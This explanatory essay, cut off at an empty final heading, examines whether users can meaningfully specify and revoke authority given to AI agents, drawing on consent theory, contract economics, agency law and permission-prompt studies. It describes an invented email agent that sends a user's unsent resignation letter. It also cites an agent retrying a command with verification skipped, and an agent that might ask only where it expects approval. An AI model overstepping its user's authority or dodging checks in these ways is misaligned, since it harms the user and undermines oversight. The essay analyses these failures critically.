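# Can people meaningfully specify and revoke the authority they give to AI agents?

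## What a person hands over to an AI agent, and when the handover is meaningful

An AI agent is a computer system, built on a language model, that takes actions through other software on someone's behalf. With the right connections, it can book and pay for a flight, not just answer questions about flights as a chatbot does. People use agents to sort their mail, edit their files, spend their money and run commands on their computers. To do these things, an agent needs authority from the person it works for, the user. Users grant that authority by clicking "Allow" on a consent screen, answering a question that pops up before a risky step, choosing options on a settings page, or giving instructions in ordinary language. It is an open question whether these methods give users real control. They resemble notice-and-consent, the practice of showing people terms and treating their click as agreement,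 which has a poor record in privacy.

### How an agent acts

The language model in an AI agent only produces text. A program around it supplies a list of tools, with a description of what each tool does and what inputs it takes. When the model writes a request to use a tool, known as a tool call, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model then chooses the next step. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for online identity, distinguishes agents from older software on the grounds that an agent's model chooses the steps as it runs, whereas developers used to fix them in advance.

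A tool call can contain very little information. Google's *Method* page for the Gmail call that deletes a message lists two inputs, the mailbox and the message's identifier. The deletion is immediate and permanent, and Google advises developers to prefer the call that moves a message to the trash. The request has no field for what the user asked for. Gmail instead checks for a token, a digital credential that lets software use an account without the password, and confirms that it covers deletion.

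Joan, an invented user, has nine thousand unread emails. She connects an email agent to her Gmail account, clicks "Allow", and types, "Tidy up my inbox, and ask me before you do anything drastic." Her delegation has three parts that do not match, although it feels like a single act.

### Access, words and intention

Joan's click gave the agent access, meaning everything it is technically able to do with her account. Access comes in scopes, each covering a range of actions and data. The broadest scope on Google's list for Gmail lets an app "read, compose, send, and permanently delete all your email". Google tells developers to request it only if they need to delete email without first moving it to the trash, and offers a narrower scope without that ability. Suppose the developer of Joan's agent requested the broad one anyway. A more careful developer could choose a narrower scope, but every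 scope on the list that covers drafts also covers sending, so a user who wants an agent to write replies and never send them cannot get that limit from the scopes alone.

Her typed sentence does not change the token. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, explains in the documentation for Claude Code, its agent for programmers, that the software enforces permission rules, while instructions "shape what Claude tries to do" and do not change the software's limits. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make the same distinction using a flight booking. A traveler could paste a card number into the conversation and tell the agent to keep to a budget, but whether it did so would depend on the model's behavior and its resistance to attack. Or the traveler could authorize purchases on a particular booking service that stores the card securely and enforces a spending cap.

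The sentence is also underspecified, meaning it leaves open something the agent must decide in order to act. Joan never defined "drastic". It might include archiving four thousand newsletters, or only deleting them, or neither, since she called the job tidying.

Joan meant for the agent to delete her drafts, and it never occurred to her that it might send one. Her drafts folder holds a resignation letter that she wrote in March and decided not to send. While clearing the folder, the agent finds a finished letter with an address on it and sends it. Gmail gives a sender 5 to 30 seconds to cancel, depending on a setting, according to Google's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*. After that, the sender can't recall the message, according to the University of Michigan's help page *Recall an Email with Undo Send*. The agent had the access it needed, and Joan's words did not clearly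 forbid sending the letter. Sending it was still overreach, meaning an action that the agent was able to take but that went beyond what she had asked for or allowed.

Moral philosophers' work on a similar problem, the scope of consent, suggests why that verdict is right even though she never mentioned sending. Dougherty (2021), in *The Scope of Consent*, asks what determines which actions a person permits by consenting. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, gives the example of an owner who lets a friend stay in her summer home while she is away, without saying whether the friend may bring a dog. For Dougherty, the answer depends on the evidence about how to interpret the owner: what she said and did, the conventions about guests, the history between the two, and anything further the friend has a duty to find out, most simply by asking. He rejects the view that it depends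 on what the owner privately intends to allow, and the view that the friend must also have understood that intention correctly. How much evidence is enough depends partly on how much harm a misunderstanding would do.

Joan's letter falls outside her permission on all three accounts. She did not intend to allow it, so she communicated no such intention, and an agent that could have asked her had poor evidence for a step with such serious consequences. In other cases the accounts disagree, and not always in the user's favor. In a case that Woodard retells, the owner says "Please, bring your dog!" while picturing a golden retriever, but the friend owns a Labrador. Intuitively, the permission covers the Labrador, even if the owner privately wanted no Labradors in the house. By the same reasoning, if Joan writes "delete all the newsletters" and forgets that she enjoys one of them, an agent that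 deletes it acts within her permission, even though she would have wanted to keep it.

Woodard objects that Dougherty's principle gives little guidance in messy cases. Applying it requires weighing conventions, history, stakes and what counts as reasonable, and the two parties will probably disagree about those things. An AI agent faces the same difficulty. South contrasts agents with conventional software, where clicking a button or choosing from a menu clearly records what the user wants; an agent has to infer the extent of its authority from loose text, forwarded threads or a photographed invoice. It can ask, but each question takes up some of the attention Joan was trying to save.

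### The controls a user meets

Besides her one sentence, Joan had another means of control in the consent screen that came before it. Such screens usually run on OAuth, a protocol through which one service lets another act on a user's account. The app requests scopes, which are specific permissions, the user accepts them, and the service issues an access token. South and colleagues note that OAuth's designers needed access to continue while the user is away. That suits an agent working overnight, but it also allows the agent to act when nobody is watching.

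Under per-action approval, the user allows or denies each action through a permission prompt that appears while the agent works. One prompt in Anthropic's documentation shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command, and four answers: yes, no, yes without asking again for commands of that form, and yes with a switch to a mode in which a second model checks actions. In practice, the user doesn't approve every action. Claude Code's Manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, but not before running a built-in set of read-only commands.

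A standing rule settles a whole class of actions in advance. Joan might want "never delete permanently" and "ask before sending". Claude Code applies deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so a broad prohibition overrides any narrower exception. The software enforces these rules, but for typed commands it matches them against the text of the command. A rule against commands that begin with "git push", which uploads code, does not block the same upload when an extra option comes between the two words. Anthropic therefore warns that such a rule is not a security boundary.

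In automated review, a second model decides whether an action can go ahead. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks actions before they run and blocks those that go beyond the request. Built-in and user-written rules allow most actions before they reach the classifier. In one example from Anthropic's engineering blog, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the classifier blocked the agent's attempt to retry it with an option to skip verification. Recent versions start interactive sessions in auto mode by default, although Anthropic cautions that it "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations.

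The last two controls are easy to confuse. A stop button cancels the running task but leaves the token valid, so the agent can start again later. Revocation withdraws the agent's authority. Google users can do this on a page that lists their linked apps and shows what each one can reach. Google states that once a user selects "Remove access", the app can no longer access the account. Google's *Learn about linked apps* notes that the app may still keep data it has already received.

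### What valid authorization requires

The fullest account of when a "yes" counts comes from medicine. In *Informed Consent*, Beauchamp and Faden (1995) list seven components: competence and voluntariness as preconditions, then disclosure, a recommendation, understanding, a decision and an authorization. They say the list is not a definition, because "informed consent" has two different meanings. In the first, a person intentionally authorizes someone to do something, with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from control by others. Going along with a proposal is not enough. In the second, a person gives whatever approval the institution's rules count as effective. A thoughtful minor can consent in the first sense but not the second. Joan's click can count in the second sense without the first, because it produces a working token whatever she understood.

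Even physicians often overlook the first meaning. Beauchamp and Faden cite a 1982 survey that asked American physicians what informed consent meant to them. Only 26 percent mentioned the patient's permission or agreement. Most seemed to think of it as explaining the condition and the treatment.

Philosophers disagree about how much a person must understand to give valid consent. Patients often fail to understand what doctors tell them, and *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (Dougherty, 2020) describes the resulting dilemma. If valid consent requires comprehension, malpractice is widespread, and if no reform could secure comprehension, insisting on it would deny people valuable treatment. Some philosophers still insist on it. Others require only that the doctor take reasonable steps to disclose the risks and that the patient understand the basic nature of the act. Dougherty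 argues that someone who fails in a duty to help another person decide cannot then appeal to the resulting choice. For example, a surgeon who never mentioned that removing the prostate causes sterility cannot use the signed consent form to justify the operation. Dougherty also leans towards requiring an understanding of the act's basic nature, but finds the case for that requirement much weaker than others have thought, since it seems possible to consent to a surprise.

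Delegating to an agent is somewhat like agreeing to a surprise, in that a person can consent without knowing the details. Joan took on an agent to avoid deciding nine thousand small matters herself, so it would be odd to call her consent defective because she could not list them. She may leave the steps open, but on Dougherty's view her consent still fails if it results from her being badly placed to judge the purpose, alternatives and risks, such as permanent deletion.

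Voluntariness is less of a problem than one might expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* gives the usual philosophical definition of coercion as, roughly, a threat to make someone seriously worse off unless they consent. A take-it-or-leave-it bundle of permissions doesn't coerce Joan in this sense, because she can walk away. But her "yes" doesn't show whether she wanted to allow deletion, because she couldn't accept sorting without it.

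How much a user must be told before consenting to an email tool should depend on what the tool will do. The Encyclopedia observes that most commercial transactions carry no duty to disclose everything relevant and check that the buyer has understood it, and that even in medicine the demands rise with the risk, impact and privacy of the intervention. By that measure, relabeling newsletters is like a blood draw, which needs little explanation, while sending letters in Joan's name is closer to surgery. In one respect, the medical model fits agents better than the commercial one, because it lets people withdraw consent. A person who has agreed to sell a car cannot take the agreement back, but a patient can call off an invasive procedure after consenting to it, as though the point of consent were "ongoing control". Users need that kind of control over an agent that holds a token and works in their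 absence, and European data protection law already requires that consent be easy to withdraw.

### Four questions

Applied to agents, these requirements come down to four questions.

1. Does the person know what the grant permits? Disclosure and understanding both bear on this. Joan would have to know that help with tidying came with a power of permanent deletion.
2. Does the agent stay within what the person meant? In the Encyclopedia's formulation, people consent to an act "under a certain description", and "tidying" does not describe mailing a resignation.
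3. Does the person's choice change what the software executes? A refusal that the agent can get around with a differently worded command has decided nothing.
4. Does withdrawal end further effects? Ongoing control requires that it should, which makes late effects important: actions that take effect after the user has stopped the agent or revoked its access.

A design that does well on one of these questions can still fail another. A permission prompt that shows the exact command and waits for an answer does well on the third question, but it doesn't help with the first if the user can't read the command or has stopped trying. South expects users to face thousands of authorization requests as agents multiply, and to approve them by reflex. Automated review can keep an agent close to the request even when the user doesn't know what the token allows. A token with Gmail's narrower scope prevents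 the agent from deleting mail without going through the trash, whatever the agent attempts, but still lets it send the resignation letter.

Withdrawal is the hardest of the four to judge from a settings page. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report the conclusions of a three-day workshop of thirty experts, which are informed judgments rather than measurements. In one of their examples, an agent gives a user's address to a restaurant, fails to get a table, and moves on to another, but the first restaurant still has the address. They also warn that when one agent has passed work to a second, the second may carry on after the user has withdrawn consent. Even with one agent, if Joan removed its access this afternoon, the resignation letter would still be in her manager's inbox. If she had also granted the scope for settings and filters, a filter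 that the agent created last week would go on sorting her mail.

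## Theory and law on incomplete instructions and ended authority

Joan could have written a longer instruction that defined "drastic", named the folders to leave alone and forbade the agent to send anything. That would have kept the resignation letter in her drafts folder, but the instruction would still have had other gaps. Economists have studied the same problem in contracts between people, and courts have long had to decide who bears the loss when someone acts for another on unclear or outdated instructions.

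### Why no instruction covers every case

The economists' ideal is a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Under such a contract, the agent would always do best by doing what the principal wanted. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) collects the reasons people can't write one. Nobody foresees every circumstance, and trying to foresee and draft for more of them may not be worth the effort. Some terms would cost too much to enforce. Others depend on facts that a court couldn't verify or that nobody can describe unambiguously. Even a promise to deliver a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 has gaps. Neither side means it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

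People also leave gaps on purpose. They may plan to renegotiate once they know more, or they may prefer to let a court with better information settle the matter. Joan's "ask me before you do anything drastic" worked like a planned renegotiation, because it put off the hard decisions until the agent had seen what was in the mailbox. But it relied on the agent to recognize a hard decision, which the agent failed to do.

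Hadfield and Hadfield-Menell argue that errors in reward functions, the scoring rules that designers use to train AI systems, are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, on the grounds that real applications involve more possible situations than anyone could specify. Users are worse placed than designers in one respect, because a designer can spend months on a reward function, whereas Joan spent perhaps ten seconds on her sentence.

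More precision can even make an instruction worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a 1991 result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about jobs where only some of the work can be measured. A school that pays teachers by test scores gives them a reason to drill for the test and neglect creative problem-solving, so a flat salary may serve it better. Similarly, "Get my inbox under a hundred messages" is clearer than "tidy up my inbox", but riskier if the agent deletes messages Joan would miss just to reach the target.

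### What fills the gaps between people

In a standard AI safety example, a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When it starts work, a vase stands in its path. Its reward function counts only boxes, so it knocks the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield ask what happens if a person is hired instead, paid per box under a contract that doesn't mention vases. She walks around the vase. Her contract has implied terms as well as written ones, and she knows roughly what they are. If she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it, lose the job, get a bad reputation with other employers, or feel ashamed.

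This worker learns the missing term from norms, courts and reputation, which also give her a reason to respect it.

AI agents have a partial substitute for the first. Language models learn from human writing, including a great deal about what people consider careless or rude, so they can often guess what a community would object to. In 2018, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treated that ability as something researchers still had to build. They also warned against replacing it with a fixed rule such as "minimize your impact", because the right answer depends on the setting. If the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment, a broken vase doesn't matter, unless the patients believe the vase is sacred and breaking it will anger the gods.

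Norms are also limited because they describe what a group will condemn, not what one person prefers. The norm was enough in the case of Joan's letter, since even an assistant with no idea whether she still wanted to resign could have known that people don't mail someone else's unsent letters unasked. The newsletter she enjoys is a harder case because no convention protects it, so the agent can only guess from her habits or ask.

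The second thing, a reason to comply, carries over less well, because an AI agent has no wages or career to lose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think such external penalties would be difficult to transfer to AI. They suggest imitating guilt instead, by designing the system to assign a penalty to any action it predicts people would judge wrongful. Courts and customers can still punish the company behind the agent. That gives the company a reason to prevent common or scandalous errors, but probably a much weaker reason to care about one user's letter.

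### When a rule or a question is worth its cost

Users can fill a gap in their instructions themselves, either by writing a rule in advance or by having the agent ask when the case comes up. Both take effort, and simple arithmetic shows when each is worthwhile.

Suppose Joan will give the agent *n* tasks. In each one there is a chance *p* that a particular case arises, and if it does, the agent will mishandle it at a loss of *L*. Without a rule, she can expect to lose *n·p·L*. A rule that works perfectly removes that loss but costs her *k* in time and thought. Writing it pays when

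*n·p·L* > *k*

Suppose that in one session in a thousand the agent would find a finished draft and wrongly send it, that the mistake would cost $200, and that writing a rule to prevent it takes a dollar's worth of Joan's time. For a single session, the rule saves 20 cents on average, so it isn't worth writing. After five sessions she breaks even, and over a year of weekly sessions the expected saving is $10.40. This is the economic argument for standing rules. However, they cover only the cases Joan thinks of, and the saving depends on the agent or the software around it following them.

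For a question, let *p* be the chance that the agent's reading of the instruction is wrong, *q* the chance that the user catches the error when asked, and *c* the cost of the interruption. A question prevents the loss only if the agent is wrong and the user notices, so asking pays when

*p·q·L* > *c*

If *p* = 0.05, *L* = $200 and *c* = $0.50, the agent's uncertain reading has an expected loss of $10, and the value of asking the question depends on the user.

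| Chance that the user catches the error (*q*) | Expected loss prevented | Net gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | $10.00 | $9.50 |
| 0.50 | $5.00 | $4.50 |
| 0.10 | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| 0.05 | $0.50 | $0.00 |
| 0.02 | $0.20 | –$0.30 |

The break-even catch rate is *c* divided by *p·L*, which is 5 percent here. That is low, but the rate rises quickly for smaller mistakes. If the error would cost $20, the user has to catch half of all errors, and if it would cost less than $10, no question is worth asking, however carefully she reads it. The rate also rises as agents improve. If the agent misreads only one instruction in two hundred, the user has to catch half of all errors even when a mistake would cost $200.

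The formula's main weakness is that it evaluates each question separately, although all the questions draw on the same limited attention. Adding questions can therefore leave a user worse off even when each one looks prudent. For example, a job might have ten risky steps, each with an expected loss of $10, and ninety minor ones at 60 cents each. If the agent asks only about the risky steps and the user catches 80 percent of the errors, she gains $75. If it asks about all hundred and her catch rate drops to 10 percent, she loses about $35. These numbers are invented, and only experiments can show how far *q* falls in practice.

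Economists make a related distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the capacity to make one's choice happen. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take it from a 1997 model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole. A user who faces a permission prompt has formal authority over the command, but she has little real authority if she can't tell a safe command from a harmful one. Frequent asking also doesn't prove that an agent is careful, because a system that pursued its own goals could ask about the steps where it expected agreement and take the rest without asking.

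The company that designs the prompt bears neither *c* nor *L*. It may even benefit from a question that catches no mistakes, because the answer leaves a record of the user's approval, and that record can matter a great deal in law.

### How agency law reads an instruction

Agency law deals with people who act for others, such as employees, brokers and lawyers. Its standard American summary is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practicing lawyers. Courts often follow the Restatement, although it is not a statute.

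Under section 2.01, an agent has actual authority if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes, in accordance with what the principal has conveyed, that the principal wants the act done. A wish that the principal kept to herself doesn't create authority, and neither does an honest but unreasonable belief. Section 2.02 adds implied authority for acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". For example, a travel agent asked to book a flight can give the airline the client's date of birth without asking again. What counts as reasonable depends on the context, any special meaning the agent knows the principal gives her words, and the agent's duty of loyalty.

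This test, like Dougherty's account of consent, rules out sending Joan's letter, because a human secretary given the same instruction could not reasonably have thought that mailing a resignation was incidental to tidying.

The same rule protects a user less if she approves without reading. Saying "yes" to a clear question conveys a wish, so it normally gives a human agent actual authority, unless the agent has reason to know that the principal misunderstood. In the last row of the table, the user catches one error in fifty, and she would still be treated as having approved the other forty-nine.

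Section 3.06 lists several ways authority can end. It can end without any announcement if circumstances change so that the agent should realize the principal would no longer agree to the agent acting for her. Under section 3.10, a principal can generally revoke authority even if she has promised not to, although she may owe damages for breaking the promise. The revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it.

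Even then, the principal may remain liable for what the agent does. Apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the agent may act for her. Under section 3.11, ending actual authority does not by itself end apparent authority, which lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably hold that belief. If a restaurant fires its buyer on Monday and he places his usual order on Tuesday with a fish supplier who hasn't heard, the restaurant probably has to pay. A careful owner therefore tells the suppliers about the dismissal.

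For Joan, stopping the agent is like dismissing the buyer. Removing its access through Google is like calling one of the suppliers, though the agent may not detect the change until its next request fails. Neither step affects a shop that has stored her card.

### Where the analogy fails

All of this applies only when the agent is a person. The Restatement's commentary explicitly excludes software. It classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", and a malfunction has the same legal consequences for the user as the malfunction of any other tool. A human agent who exceeds her authority may have to compensate the principal, and sometimes the third party, but an AI agent can't be liable to anyone. The tests of reasonable belief and notice would also have to be adapted for AI agents. A judge might ask what a reasonable person would have understood from Joan's sentence,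 but would be borrowing that standard from agency law, which doesn't itself apply.

Treating the agent as a tool makes the law simpler but leaves the user worse off. A tool can't exceed its authority, so whatever it does counts as the user's own act. American contract law already leans this way. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, under which automated programs can form a binding contract even if no human knew what they did or reviewed the terms. The same reasoning applies to companies that use their own software. In 2024, Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and the tribunal rejected the argument.

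Air Canada ran its own chatbot and dealt directly with the customer, whereas Joan's agent involves her, its developer, the company that trained the model, and Google. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that current technical protocols can prove that an agent had technical authorization. They can't establish who is legally responsible for the agent, under what legal authority it acted, or whether anyone validly granted that authority. The paper proposes an ambitious registry that would tie every agent to a legal person and to machine-readable legal terms, and its warnings of economic instability go well beyond its evidence. But it is right about the limits of technical authorization. Joan's token proves that she clicked "Allow", but a court couldn't determine from it whether she had authorized the letter.

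### Whether the user's permission is enough

A service that an agent visits may object to the agent's actions, just as the user may. The leading American case is *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon from a customer's account. In March 2026, Amazon won a preliminary injunction that kept the assistant out of those accounts. On August 4, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes the decision in detail.

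The federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. The judges read "whoever" to mean a person. Because the assistant is a tool, they wrote, it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", as quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Amazon's claim under a similar California statute failed for the same reason.

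The ruling is a narrow win for users. The court decided that the customer herself was accessing Amazon, so it did not decide whether a customer's permission overrides Amazon's refusal. According to Rijo, it mattered that the Comet browser runs on the customer's own machine and fetches Amazon's pages itself. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back, but those servers never contact Amazon's directly. An email agent that uses a token from its developer's servers looks more like the service in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. In that 2016 case, the same court found a company liable for continuing to access Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop, even though Facebook's users had given it permission. The judges in the Amazon case did not think that precedent fitted Comet cleanly, and *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity*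 (Mealey's, 2026) reports that they noted the limits of their own holding.

Amazon can also still set rules through its terms of service, so a customer may be breaking her contract with Amazon by giving the permission that defeats a hacking claim. The August decision concerned only whether Amazon was likely enough to win to deserve an injunction in the meantime, and it sent the case back to the district court. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

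Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, treat such conflicts as another problem of incomplete contracts, in which someone must hold the power to decide whether a user may operate her account through a machine. If platforms hold it, users and developers invest too little in agents because they fear that a platform will lock them out once they have built something useful. If users hold it, developers have too little reason to prevent harm to the platform and other people. Zhang and Xu favor certification, under which a platform could not refuse an agent merely for being automated if the agent met standards that included explicit authorization, an auditable record, and revocability. They support this proposal with a theoretical model and illustrative simulations. It also depends on certifiers being able to verify that revocation works, which is technically demanding.

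### Rules on withdrawal and stopping

The best-known legal right to withdraw is in Article 7(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. People may withdraw consent to the use of their personal data at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting was. But withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, and it doesn't undo a purchase or recall a letter. The right also covers only data use that is legally based on consent. If an agent's developer reads Joan's mail because it needs to in order to perform its contract with her, Article 7(3) doesn't apply, and she has to end the contract instead.

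The EU's AI Act addresses stopping more directly. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, so the rule usually won't cover an ordinary email or shopping agent. The Act does not say what a safe state is for an agent halfway through a job. If an agent booking a trip has paid for the flight but not booked the hotel, stopping it at once may be worse than letting it finish.

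*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and finds binding stopping requirements in only seven. None of the forty fully explains how to coordinate an interruption, what to preserve, or when the system may start again. The survey covers legal texts and doesn't measure how well companies' stop controls work. Perez is mainly concerned with institutions' power to halt dangerous systems rather than a user's right to stop her own agent, but his argument that a button is only part of a stop applies to both. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a Massachusetts subway station and lay trapped for more than twenty minutes while riders passed, none of whom pressed the marked stop button. The user of an AI agent may not see that something has gone wrong, and stopping the agent in one place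 may leave its activity running in another.

US law makes customers responsible for telling their bank when they revoke someone's authority to transfer their money electronically. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, limits what a customer can lose to unauthorized transfers. But a transfer doesn't count as unauthorized if the customer gave the person who made it the means of access, such as a card and its code, unless she had already told the bank that this person's transfers were no longer authorized. The official commentary applies this even to a person who exceeds the authority given. If a woman lends her nephew her debit card for groceries and he withdraws $400, she bears the loss. Even if she tells him to stop, she remains liable for any later transfers he makes with the card until she tells the bank he is no longer authorized.

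Regulation E does not mention AI agents. If the developer counts as the person with access, the same rule applies as for the nephew, and the user pays for overreach until she notifies the bank. If the agent is a tool, as in the Amazon ruling, the bank could argue that she made the transfer herself. Either way, she would have trouble recovering the money from the bank, although she might have a claim against the developer.

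Official advice for users is more practical than any of these rules. In October 2026, the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) published *Cuidado con lo que le confías* ("Be careful what you entrust to it"), a ten-point guide to AI assistants and agents. It compares an instruction like "review my mail and take care of everything" to a blank check. It advises users to specify whom the agent may write to, how much it may spend, what it must not touch and when it must stop and ask. The guide warns that written limits only guide the agent and do not replace permissions and confirmations. It also tells users to avoid "always allow" unless they really need it and understand its scope. Users may be responsible for what they let the agent do, according to the guide.

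The AEPD cautions that deleting a chat, deleting a memory and removing a connected app have different effects, and that users must go separately to each outside service that has kept their data. *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques* (Hennis, 2026) summarizes the AEPD's tenth point as advice to learn how to stop the agent and revoke its access before the need arises.

The guide is advice, and much of it applies only "when the service allows". Some of the advice also conflicts. The AEPD wants users to require confirmation before the agent sends, publishes, shares, deletes, pays, signs up for anything or accepts terms, but it also says that accepting every permission out of tiredness is not control. Requiring these confirmations from an agent working through nine thousand emails could easily cause that tiredness. The AEPD's answer is that users should read what they approve and check the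 recipient, amount, date and attachment each time.

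## Studies of privacy notices, app permissions and cookie banners

The AEPD advises people to read every request before approving it, an idea that is older than AI agents. In the late 1990s, the US Federal Trade Commission chose to let websites regulate themselves on privacy, expecting that companies would publish their policies and customers would read them and pick the sites with the best terms. European law also relies on consent, though it sets stricter conditions. Researchers have since measured what people do with privacy policies, phone permissions and cookie banners. Most of the results are discouraging, but many people have refused requests when the question was clear and refusing was easy.

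### The cost of reading

In 2008, McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, estimated how much time the American plan would take. They collected the policies of 75 of the most popular websites. The median length was about 2,500 words, or ten minutes' reading at 250 words a minute. From audience data, they estimated that an average American internet user visited 1,462 different sites a year. Reading each policy once would take

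1,462 × 10 minutes ≈ 244 hours a year

Reading the policies in full would take 40 minutes a day, at a time when people spent roughly 72 minutes a day online. Skimming them would still take 154 hours a year, or about 25 minutes a day, based on an online test in which 212 participants typically needed about six minutes to find the company's street address in a policy. McDonald and Cranor valued the time for full reading at $781 billion a year across the United States, where online advertising brought in about $21 billion in 2007.

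The estimate is of how long it would take to read the policies, not how long people actually spent reading them. Its least certain input is the number of sites, because McDonald and Cranor had only weekly and monthly audience figures and had to scale them up to a year. Half as many sites would still mean twenty minutes of reading a day. They also point out that people may not need to read everything, since someone who worries only about credit card theft can skip the policy of a site that doesn't take cards.

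For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2016), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Of these, 74 percent chose a "quick join" option that accepted the privacy policy without opening it. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on the policy, which should have taken half an hour to read. Everyone then saw the terms of service, which should have taken about 16 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The terms let NameDrop share data with the National Security Agency and with employers, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Ninety-three percent agreed to the terms, and 98 percent missed these clauses.

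Older adults behaved in much the same way, although they say they worry more about privacy. *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (2022) describes a similar test that the same researchers ran in June 2017 with 500 Americans aged 50 and over. Of these, 77.6 percent skipped the privacy policy, and 83.4 percent accepted terms that required a kidney or other "redundant organ".

Participants had little at stake in these experiments. The researchers told the older group that they were evaluating a site before its launch and could delete their accounts afterwards, and some may have guessed that the kidney clause would not be enforced. But people appear to be no more careful with real companies. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite a study of software sellers in which fewer than 0.2 percent of more than 48,000 users opened the terms of service. In one survey, though, 65 percent of those over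 50 said they read privacy policies.

### Short lists of permissions

People can overlook even a short list of permissions. In 2011, Android phones showed a screen before each installation that listed the permissions the app requested, and the user could accept all of them or cancel. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones in a coffee shop. In each group, about 17 percent looked at the permissions. The researchers could assess the attention of 24 people in the coffee shop, and ten of them didn't know that the screen listed permissions.

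Many of those who read the list would have misunderstood it. The survey asked 302 people three multiple-choice questions each about what particular permissions allowed an app to do. Only 8 got all three right, and the average respondent got 21 percent right. Some errors came from the wording. Android listed the permission to place phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money", and about a third of respondents thought it let an app charge purchases to their credit card. However, an answer counted as right only if it included every correct option and no wrong one. About half of all answers included at least one correct option. Many people therefore had a rough idea of what they were allowing but did not know its limits.

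These figures give a rough sense of how often a user might catch a bad request. Respondents who said they had looked at permissions answered 30 percent of the questions correctly. If catching a bad request requires both looking and understanding, about one person in twenty would do it. In the earlier hypothetical example of a $200 mistake, asking a question becomes worthwhile at that rate. A quiz score is only a crude measure of whether someone would notice a harmful app, but the result suggests that the low catch rates in that example were plausible.

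Some people used to look at permission warnings but stopped because of habituation, the decline of attention to a prompt as people see it repeatedly. About 90 percent of Android apps came with these warnings, so users were accustomed to dismissing them. Ten people in the coffee shop knew about the list but ignored it, and three of them said that they used to read it. One woman stopped worrying about apps that requested her location because so many did.

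That is consistent with habituation, but it relies on what a few people remembered. Felt and colleagues observed each person only once, so they could not measure how quickly attention falls, which would require following the same people through many prompts. In their coffee-shop test, more people had never noticed the list than had grown tired of it.

### Permission for one context, use in another

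Even users who read the installation screen carefully had to judge an app's requests before they had seen it at work. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) gave 36 people modified Android phones to use as their own for a week. The phones logged 27 million requests for protected resources, or more than 100,000 per person per day. In three quarters of cases, nothing on the phone showed the user that the app was running. In one case, Spotify scanned for nearby Wi-Fi networks, which can reveal a phone's location, while the participant was playing Solitaire.

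At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants screenshots taken when apps had requested sensitive resources, and asked whether they would have blocked the request. Thirty of the 36 would have blocked at least one. Participants wanted to block 35 percent of the 423 requests they reviewed, most often because the app didn't seem to need the data. One said, "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am."

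The 35 percent may overstate how much participants would block in practice, because saying "block" in an interview had no consequences. On a working phone, blocking might have disabled a feature they wanted. But their objections were specific and concerned apps they had chosen to use.

iPhones already worked differently, with a prompt the first time an app wanted certain kinds of data. Wijesekera and colleagues argue that this isn't enough. A person might sensibly let an app read her location while she is using it and be surprised to learn that it continues when the phone is in her pocket. Prompting every time is impossible, however. Even if the phone asked only when an app was about to obtain a location, read browsing history, or read or send text messages, it would have to interrupt its owner about 5,100 times a day, or once every 17 seconds. A possible compromise, which *The Feasibility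 of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) proposes, is a model that detects when the circumstances have changed, so that the phone asks again only then.

### How design changes the answer

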